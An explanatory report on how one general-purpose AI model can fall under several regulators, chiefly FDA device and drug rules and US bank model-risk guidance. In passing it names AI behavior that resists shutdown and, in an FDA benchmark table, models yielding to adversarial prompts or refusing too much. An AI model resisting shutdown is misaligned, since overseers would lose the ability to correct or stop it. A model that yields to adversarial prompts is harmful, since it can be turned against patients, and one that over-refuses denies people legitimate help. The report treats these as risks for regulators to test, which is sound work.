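# When one AI model falls under several regulators with different evidence standards

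## How one AI model comes under several regulators

People can adapt a general-purpose AI model to many tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots. Developers train these models on large amounts of text and other data, largely by making them predict missing or upcoming words, so the training is not aimed at a particular job such as reading scans or scoring loan applications. Other companies then build products on the model. A software firm can turn it into a diagnostic aid for doctors, a bank can use it to assess borrowers, and a carmaker can put it in a vehicle. Although all three use the same model, the software firm answers to a medical regulator, the bank to a banking supervisor, and the carmaker to a road-safety agency.

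Each of these authorities decided what counts as proof before such models existed. A medical regulator expects test results, and sometimes clinical studies, before a manufacturer sells a product. A banking supervisor expects a bank to check its own models critically and explain its decisions. Companies that build or use one model can therefore face several requests for evidence about what is in some sense the same thing, in different forms and at different times.

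The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, discussed general-purpose models in medical devices in a briefing for its digital health advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). The briefing calls them "foundation models". Developers do not typically create such a model for an individual product, and the companies that adapt it are usually separate from the company that trained it. A tool that picks out tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report could both run on one model.

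### Authority over uses, products and firms

No government has a department of knives, but many rules apply to them. Airports keep them out of aircraft cabins, many governments restrict the carrying of switchblades, licensing boards decide who may operate on patients, and hospitals count surgical instruments to avoid leaving any inside a patient. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares general-purpose models to the Swiss army knife and concludes that no single law or regulatory body will be enough to govern them. The paper's own example is a restaurant that uses a model to take orders, which seems harmless, and later lets the same model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies. A mistake in the second use can kill someone, even though the model has not changed.

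Most regulators have authority over a use, a product or a firm, and very few have authority over a technology as such. A banking supervisor has authority over a bank, including models the bank never sells. A road-safety agency has authority over vehicles and their parts, whatever software they contain. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a 2026 discussion paper quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Innolitics. Some European law takes the same approach. Lawyers usually describe the Data Act as a law about connected products and switching between cloud providers, but Gauci (2026), in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that it can also apply to generative AI because its scope depends on what a system does and how a company sells it.

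For the FDA, the deciding fact is a product's intended use, meaning the purpose for which a company offers it. Software is a medical device if, among other criteria, the company intends it for the diagnosis, cure, treatment or prevention of disease. The FDA can infer this intention from the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it, so the company's own description does not settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress has excluded some software from the definition, including programs for hospital administration and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle.

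One model can be used in several products in the same hospital, each with a quite different legal status. An assistant that only handles insurance paperwork and a program for training medical staff are probably not medical devices. A program that analyzes a particular patient's data and proposes a diagnosis is a device, and the FDA concentrates its oversight on programs of this kind. Some other products may technically be devices but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements.

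The test works well when a product does what its maker intends, but a generative model may not. The FDA gives the example of an app that looks up reported interactions between a herb and a drug. The conventional version is low-risk software that the agency generally leaves alone. A version with the same stated purpose but a generative model and weak controls might start telling patients to take a different combination, which amounts to directing treatment. A tool for summarizing a doctor's conversation with a patient could likewise add a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. The American health-law firm Hall Render therefore advises companies, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), to consider a product's realistic outputs as well as their own claims for it.

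### The model, the deployed product and the firm

Rules can apply to three layers. The bottom layer is the model as its developer trained it. The middle layer is the deployed product, which is the model as someone has configured it for one use, with instructions, tools, an interface and safeguards. The top layer is the firm that uses the product on patients, borrowers or passengers, with its staff and procedures. The EU's AI Act explicitly separates the lower two. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains that the Act treats a model as a component, which becomes an "AI system" only once someone adds further parts such as a user interface.

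Different parties hold the evidence at each layer, so a regulator that questions only one of them gets only part of it. The developer knows the model's architecture, its training data, its results in the developer's own tests, and when the next update is coming. The product maker has test results for the configured version. Only the firm that uses the product knows what happened afterward, such as which applicants it turned down, which suggestions its doctors overruled, and who complained.

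Legal responsibility often falls on a party that lacks the evidence. The FDA acknowledges that device makers may find it hard to obtain details of a model's architecture, training methods or data from its developer. In its guidance on ordinary off-the-shelf software, where the problem is milder, the agency wrote that the manufacturer "generally gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility". That rule is workable for a database or an operating system, because the manufacturer can test most of what matters from the outside, but it is more demanding when the bought-in software produces the medical content itself.

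In lending, regulation can extend up the layers from the model to the decision itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the layers slightly more finely and finds that rules apply to a lender's model in three places: the lender must validate the model and test it for bias, it must give reasons for the model's outputs, and the law regulates the credit decision itself. Regulators of this kind already governed the decision when people made it. When a model is used, they mainly add a requirement for evidence of how the decision was reached. The lender holds much of that evidence, which the developer cannot see.

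Scholars disagree about which layer deserves most attention. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) favor rules on uses and their effects, because rules on the model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Lending, legal drafting and children's stories raise such different concerns that a rule on the model has to ignore nearly everything that makes each of them risky. Regulators can then rely only on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are poor guides to harm.

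The case for regulating the model itself rests on a different kind of danger. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point to help with building weapons, offensive hacking and behavior that resists shutdown. Training determines these capabilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and nobody can see them by examining a single application. A bank examiner could check a lending tool carefully and never learn that the model inside it is also good at breaking into computers.

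Both arguments seem right about the risks they address. A wrong insulin dose or an unfair loan refusal arises from how a model is used, so the FDA or a banking supervisor is well placed to catch it. Dangerous capabilities are a matter for whoever can test the model itself. Existing law mostly regulates uses. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Duties fell mostly on firms that deploy or buy AI, on platforms, and on firms already under supervision. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it. The sample leaves out the United States, where a 2025 California law places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

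### Five questions that define an evidence standard

An evidence standard sets what kind of proof a regulator requires, how much, when, and who must supply it. Regulators can use the same word for different requirements. "Validation" in a bank and "validation" of a medical device involve different work on different objects, so it helps to ask five questions about any standard.

1. What do the tests cover? They may cover the model alone, the deployed product, or the whole process in which a firm uses it. The approach on which the FDA sought comments in 2026 would test the final device as users meet it, as Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports.
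2. What is the comparator? An error rate of 3 percent may be excellent or dreadful, depending on the alternative. Most AI devices on the US market got there because the maker showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other regulators might compare a product with a competent professional, or with a fixed threshold.
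3. Does the evidence come before release or after it? Premarket review means that a regulator examines the evidence before a company may sell the product. Postmarket monitoring gathers evidence from actual use, which is more realistic but arrives when people are already exposed.
4. Who bears the burden of proof? If a maker must show that a product is safe, missing evidence keeps the product off the market. If an authority or an injured customer must show that it is dangerous, the same missing evidence leaves it on sale.
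5. What happens when the product changes? The Congressional Research Service describes a US device system that evaluates a product at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally require a new submission, unless the regulator has accepted a plan for them in advance.

The fifth question is particularly difficult for general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum extend their comparison to a Swiss army knife that can sharpen its own blade and change the blade's shape. The developer may also update the model on its own schedule, which can change a medical device that uses the model without any decision by the device's maker.

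### Conflict, accumulation and gap

Two regulators can give different answers to all five questions without contradicting each other. For example, one may want tests before release and the other records after release, and a company can supply both. Whether their requirements conflict depends on which of three situations the company is in, and people often confuse these situations.

Suppose a fire inspector orders a shopkeeper to leave the back door unlocked during opening hours, but the shop's license requires the shopkeeper to lock it during those hours. This is a strict conflict, because meeting either demand means breaking the other.

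The same shopkeeper may need both a hygiene inspection and an electrical inspection. That means two visits, two fees and a good deal of paperwork, but passing one inspection does not prevent passing the other. The requirements accumulate without contradicting each other, though together they can be expensive enough to put a small firm out of business.

A gap is a case where no regulator asks for evidence. In many countries, a company that sells ladders must meet a safety standard and an employer must check the ladders its staff climb, but nobody inspects an old ladder that someone lends to a neighbor.

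The shop door also shows that an apparent conflict can be easy to resolve. A door with a push bar, which opens from the inside and stays shut from the outside, would serve the purposes of both rules, even though it wouldn't exactly satisfy the wording of either. Anyone who claims a strict conflict should therefore be able to identify two precise demands on the same object at the same time. This is harder than it seems with AI models. If a medical regulator wanted long, cautious answers and a banking supervisor wanted short, definite reasons, each product maker could configure its own product to comply. The demands could conflict only over something the products share, chiefly the model itself, its version, or the information its developer is willing to release.

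Gaps in oversight are easier to find. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), estimates put the number of mental health apps in the tens of thousands, and most of those on sale are consumer wellness products that the agency has not reviewed. At that time, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none for mental health. Some of this gap is deliberate, because Congress excluded healthy-lifestyle software from FDA oversight, and other laws, such as consumer protection law, may still apply. But users may not know whether their app is a wellness product or a regulated medical device. In finance, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also finds a gap, because the sector's rules do not cover delegation from one firm to another.

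The three situations need different remedies. When two demands strictly conflict, someone with the authority to do so must rewrite one of them or decide which takes priority. When demands accumulate, regulators could accept the same evidence or divide the work between them. Neither step fixes a gap, because someone must first be given the duty to ask for evidence.

The kinds of evidence that different regulators want for one model may be incompatible, or they may mostly add up. The FDA has long handled combination products, such as a syringe prefilled with a drug, by giving one of its internal centers the lead. The parallel with AI is appealing but far from exact, because a filled syringe is a single product with one main purpose, reviewed entirely by one agency, while a general-purpose model is a component of many products under agencies with separate laws.

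## Benchmarks and clinical evidence in medicine

The FDA applies one standard of proof in its drug center and another in its device center, which reviews everything from tongue depressors to diagnostic software. Either center may review an AI model, because a company can use the model to produce evidence about a drug or build it into a device.

### Substantial evidence and reasonable assurance

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires proof that a drug is safe and "substantial evidence" that it is effective. The Act defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. A well-controlled study compares the drug with a control, such as a placebo, another dose or an existing treatment, and guards against bias, usually by assigning patients at random. For decades the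 FDA generally expected two such trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

A device needs a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Manufacturers can support this with controlled trials, but FDA regulations also accept partly controlled studies, well-documented case histories and significant experience with a device already on sale. The looser rule makes practical sense because a laboratory can check much of a glucose meter's performance against a reference instrument without waiting for patient outcomes, and because manufacturers revise devices far more often than drug companies change a molecule.

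How much a device maker must prove depends on the device's risk, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical data. The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Most other devices that need review go through premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after the relevant section of the Act. The maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one, the "predicate", so any weaknesses in the case for the predicate carry over to the 510(k).

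Few AI devices have the kind of evidence required of drugs. *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution*, a vendor's guide, summarizes an April 2025 study in JAMA Network Open that covered 903 AI devices. Makers had reported clinical performance studies for 55.9 percent of them, and only 12 had evidence from randomized trials.

### Software that the law does not treat as a device

Some software is subject to neither standard. Section 520(o) of the Act, which Congress added in 2016, removes five kinds of software function from the device definition. These include hospital administration, healthy-lifestyle programs, certain electronic patient records, and software that only stores, transfers or displays data such as laboratory results.

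The fifth exclusion, for software that supports clinical decisions, matters most for language models. A program that gives a health professional recommendations about a patient can fall outside the definition if it does not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation so as not to rely primarily on the software. A doctor can check a guideline that a language model cites, but not the computation that led the model to choose it, so what counts as the "basis" is debatable. The exclusion covers only advice to professionals, so a chatbot that gives the same advice directly to patients does not qualify.

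### AI that produces evidence about a drug

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI whose results a company uses to support a drug application. The draft leaves out AI for discovering drugs and for routine office work. One of its examples concerns a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants a model to pick out those who can safely go home. The FDA proposes seven steps:

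1. The company defines the question, here which participants are at low enough risk to leave.
2. It defines the context of use: what the model will do, and what other evidence will bear on the same question.
3. It assesses the model's risk by combining the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high here, because the model alone decides who goes home and a mistake could kill someone. A model that checks how full vials are has less influence if staff also measure samples from each batch.
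4. It plans how to establish that the model's output is credible for this use, including the training data, the independent test data and the performance measures. Higher risk calls for a more demanding plan.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. It decides whether the model is adequate. If not, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modeling approach or give up the proposed use.

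The law firm Covington still described the guidance as a draft on August 24, 2026, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Suppose the model in the example is a general-purpose model that reads patients' notes. During the trial, the drug center asks whether the model's output is credible enough to support a decision about the study. The FDA does not approve the model, and the drug must still meet the substantial-evidence standard. After the drug goes on sale, a software firm could offer hospitals the same model to identify patients who need observation. That product would probably be a device, and the firm would have to give the device center reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective.

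The drug standard can apply to software even more directly. A separate FDA draft guidance from September 2023 covers apps that drug companies supply with their medicines. If a company wants the drug's label to state that the app improves patients' health, it needs substantial evidence for that claim. Another firm could sell similar software as a device without meeting that standard.

### The device center's proposal of August 2026

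On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA says the paper proposes no policy change and does not set out the evidence the agency expects in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas fit its existing legal powers. Covington warns that formal policy could be years away, since the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance came years later.

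The FDA normally tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch reports that, according to the agency, the range for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Examiners cannot test doctors on every case they will meet either, so the FDA's device center borrows from medical training, in which doctors sit exams, practice under supervision and undergo periodic re-evaluation.

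How much evidence a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. From least to most independent, a device may offer information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease, direct someone toward an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as relayed by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, although it too is only information. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

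Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as less directive. Products for patients might rank higher than products for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, since a chat that begins with general information may end with instructions.

The device center would begin with benchmarks, which are reusable tests that do not involve treating patients. The maker would run them on the finished device, choosing from ten elements based on the device's intended use and risk.

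| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | Slow escalation, false reassurance, needless alarms |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Yielding to adversarial prompts, drifting over a long conversation, refusing too much |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Errors about guidelines, contraindications and interactions |
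| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function, wrong unit conversions |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Unclear or coercive wording, encouraging users to trust too much |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
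| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Differences by population, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agentic behavior | Agentic competence | Unsafe plans, missed tool errors, irreversible actions without a human check |

The maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, including any language models used as graders, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The FDA is also considering whether independent third parties could maintain the test data or run parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. A model may have seen the answers in training, and many models may already score near the maximum.

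Because benchmarks may miss problems that arise in real care, the maker would then confirm the results in one of five ways, listed here from least to most rigorous:

- Retrospective evaluation runs the device on past inputs from real patients.
- Shadow deployment runs it alongside live care and records its outputs, which the treating staff do not see.
- Standardized patient interactions use trained actors.
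- In clinician adjudication, doctors judge how the device handled real cases.
- A prospective study follows patients from the start and may assign them at random.

Some devices would not need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". Unlike a placebo-controlled drug trial, which measures what happens to patients, this comparison can only show whether an answer was as good as a doctor's. The FDA also asks how large these studies should be, which is just as hard to decide for self-driving cars.

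In its most far-reaching proposal, the device center is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after release. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

### Support and criticism

Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance and has argued for this exchange since 2024, considers it the most important idea in the paper. A premarket study covers one version of the model and one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as the model and its users change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that she also welcomed the focus on monitoring,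 because she thinks current standards are too loose.

The FDA has offered such an exchange before. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the device-regulation specialist Adrienne Lenz recalls earlier guidance that let later data fill gaps in the evidence of effectiveness. In her experience, the device center has been reluctant to use it. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

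The exchange is easiest to justify where failures are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to correct, but some medical failures are neither. If an app gives a bad insulin dose and the patient is hospitalized, the hospital staff may never connect the two. The TEMPO pilot program already goes further than the discussion paper by letting companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

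The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to the central idea. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the FDA to evaluate performance on defined tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency", which imply a general, human-like ability.

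This worry is reasonable because language models' abilities are much less even than people's. A doctor who can manage kidney failure can almost certainly also notice that a patient's recorded weight is impossible, so an employer can learn a lot about a doctor from an exam. For a language model, a high score on hard questions is weaker evidence that it can handle easy ones. The FDA's design partly addresses this, since the maker would test a finished device on elements that suit its intended use. But buyers may still mistake a pass for a license to practice.

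The Chamber accepts the two measures of risk but wants objective criteria for applying them. Otherwise, two companies could rate similar devices differently, and a small difference in rating could bring a much heavier burden. It also opposes treating a product as riskier just because it is for patients. An app that collects points to raise at the next appointment is far less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose today.

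Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how those levels relate to the three legal classes of device, so a company cannot yet work out what it would have to submit. Lenz notes that makers are supposed to derive pass marks from a device's design requirements, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

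Other critics focus on who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to answer for the safety and performance of their tools, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. US states license doctors, so a federal test of clinical competence comes close to what the states already regulate.

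### What the FDA has cleared

The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. After the August paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that none of them was "generative AI-enabled". But on June 25, 2026, the company UpDoc had already announced the clearance of what it describes as the first software device to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

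The FDA's records confirm that UpDoc was cleared, but not that it uses a language model. The FDA (2025) cleared the product (K253281) in a letter of December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A health professional sets the treatment plan, including the doses, the glucose targets and the rules for changing a dose. Patients report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking, and the software works out the next dose from the plan. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model or generative AI.

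UpDoc's patent does describe a language model, but Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* reports that the patent puts the dosing logic in a separate clinical algorithm. Both accounts can be true. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If a language model only conducts the conversation and fixed rules set the dose, the agency may not count the product as generative. That inference from the definition is open to challenge, because a model that recorded a spoken "115" as "150" would feed the wrong number into a sound formula. UpDoc limits the effect of such an error by capping each dose change at 20 percent unless the health professional sets another limit.

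The FDA has cleared UpDoc's insulin calculator, which patients can talk to. The predicate was an older insulin calculator without the chat and voice features. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but according to the summary attached to the clearance letter, "No clinical testing was performed." The clearance is therefore a poor precedent for a product in which a language model itself produces the medical advice. The FDA has given a few such products "breakthrough" status, including tools that draft radiology reports. That status gives developers closer contact with reviewers but does not allow them to sell the product.

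### Approving changes in advance

UpDoc's clearance also included a change control plan, in which the maker describes each planned change, explains how it will make and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can update the device without a new submission as long as it keeps to the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new 510(k), and selling the altered device without one is illegal. According to Covington, the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

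UpDoc's plan covers changes such as new default settings, newly approved insulins, more languages and new ways of entering data. An update must pass every automated test before the company releases it. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

Tests like these suit fixed rules. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so a plan for one would need pass marks based on error rates. Planning is also harder when the model's developer, rather than the device maker, decides on updates, and no category in UpDoc's plan mentions replacing a language model. The August paper raises the question of how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. Makers could repeat the original benchmarks after each update and compare the scores. Innolitics has suggested running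 a fixed test every night to catch changes the developer does not announce. Both methods detect a change only if it affects something the tests cover.

### What clinical evidence cannot show about other uses

A clinical study tests one configuration of a model on one task in one group of patients. If a device that uses the model performs well, the reason may be the parts around the model. In a product built like UpDoc's, fixed rules would produce a safe dose even if the model's knowledge of insulin were very poor. A lender that used the same model without those rules would learn almost nothing from the device's results.

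Some benchmark results are stronger evidence about the model itself. If the model changes its answers when a tester rewords a medical question, a bank using the same model has reason to suspect the same problem with loan applications. A good result is less informative. A model that understands patients equally well in every dialect may still treat borrowers unfairly, because unfair lending can arise from facts such as an address, which the medical test did not examine.

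The FDA is just as cautious about drugs. A company that has proved that a drug relieves arthritis must run new trials before it can market the same molecule for cancer, though much of what it has learned about the drug's chemistry, manufacture and side effects still applies.

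## Validation and reasons for decisions in finance

A bank can usually start using a model without asking its supervisor. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device, whereas bank examiners judge whether the bank itself chose, tested and monitored the model properly. The main models that need approval first are those some large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Ordinary lending models and fraud filters do not need it.

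Three federal agencies do most of the bank supervision in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. On April 17, 2026, they jointly replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, contains the shared text. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

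### What the April guidance asks of a bank

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that "applies statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not spreadsheet arithmetic or a fixed rule that isn't based on such theories, such as one that rejects every applicant under 18.

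How closely a bank should examine a model depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose (how important that business is). If a bank decides that a model predicting branch queues is immaterial, it can keep the model on a list and occasionally check that nothing has changed. A model that decides mortgage applications needs much closer examination. The agencies also want banks to consider risk across models, because several that share data or assumptions can fail together. They wrote this about conventional models, but the same concern applies to a bank that has built twenty tools on one language model.

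Validation is the bank's own critical check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. It generally comes before first use, though the agencies accept that an urgent need may justify starting earlier under tighter limits. For a model that predicts defaults, the bank would examine:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. A model built only on years of low unemployment should worry a validator. If the theory is hard to inspect, the bank can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.
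- **Outcomes analysis:** whether predictions match events. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 4 percent chance of default and 9 percent defaulted, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

The people who validate a model must provide what the agencies call "effective challenge". They need to understand the model, be independent enough to criticize it, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

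Like a device maker, a bank that buys a model may not get the vendor's code, data or method. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, have it validated, and document any customization. For a purchased credit score, outcomes analysis can make up for much of what the vendor withholds, because the bank has its own records of who repaid.

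Testing on past loans works less well for a language model. Suppose a bank tests one on corporate loans from 2020. The training text may have included news of which borrowers later went bankrupt, so the model could score well by using memorized outcomes. A bank that cannot see the training data will struggle to rule this out. Its safest test is to wait for new loans to be repaid or default, which takes years.

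### Two limits of the guidance

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance. According to a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. An examiner who finds that a bank skipped an independent validation must therefore connect the omission to such a violation or practice before acting. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this disclaimer among the main changes from the 2011 guidance, along with a narrower definition of a model and simpler expectations for validating vendors' models.

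The disclaimer is part of a wider dispute about how readily examiners should criticize banks. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to drop recent policies that raise the threshold for such criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator argued that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

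The other limit matters more for general-purpose models. In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance can therefore apply to only part of a lending process. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes the figures to a conventional scoring formula, the guidance covers only the formula. A careful validator would still check those figures, because the guidance treats input quality as part of testing a model.

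Novelty is an odd reason to ask for less evidence, but the agencies also had a practical worry. People familiar with bank examinations told Reuters that officials fear formal guidance on AI could soon be out of date (*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Daily Record, 2026). The agencies planned to gather views first. In its bulletin on the April guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The agencies were still planning the request in June, and there is no clear sign that they have issued it since.

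By June, AI was already coming up in every bank examination, according to one of The Daily Record's sources. Examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits, who had the authority to shut it down, and how the bank would manage without a vendor whose system had been breached. At that stage they were gathering information and had not restricted particular uses.

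### Frameworks for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that covers what the April guidance left out. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order, which uses it for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies to customer-service chatbots as well as to more capable systems. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

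The OCC arranges sixteen topics under six "pillars", with some topics appearing under more than one.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | A record of permitted actions, users and data |
| Risk | What follows if it is wrong | An assessment of whether mistakes are reversible |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorized actions | Human approval before the system acts |
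| Oversight | Who watches the system and answers for it | A named owner; limits that trigger a report |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | A tested shutdown and a fallback process |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Test results, audits and checks on vendors |

The OCC's framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers by the consequences of failure, how far the bank hands over decisions, and the amount of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds other possible factors, including how sensitive the data are and how well the bank can explain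 the result.

The FDA device center's August proposal sorts medical products along much the same lines, although the two regulators still want different evidence.

The framework leaves vendor oversight mainly to the bank and places checks on vendors under the assurance pillar. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may need to adapt its validation if it uses an outside model that the supplier continuously updates, and it may reassess a use after a material change. The bank may also repeat its privacy review when the model or its provider changes. The framework places no new duty on a developer that changes its model, though the change may create several for the bank.

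The words "may" and "could" are deliberate. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standard, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners also should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. But banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder (2026) in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, so a bank that knows what examiners are likely to ask will probably prepare answers.

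State supervisors had acted first. On September 16, 2026, their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a guide for examining AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The guide covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

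A week later, state attorneys general took the matter to Congress. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The OCC's framework has since narrowed that gap for examiners of national banks, without imposing new duties on the banks.

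### The duty to give reasons

Supervisors examine models largely to protect the bank and its depositors, while a separate body of law protects the applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, generally requires the lender to send a notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The reasons must be the principal ones and describe factors that the lender actually considered. A lender does not meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

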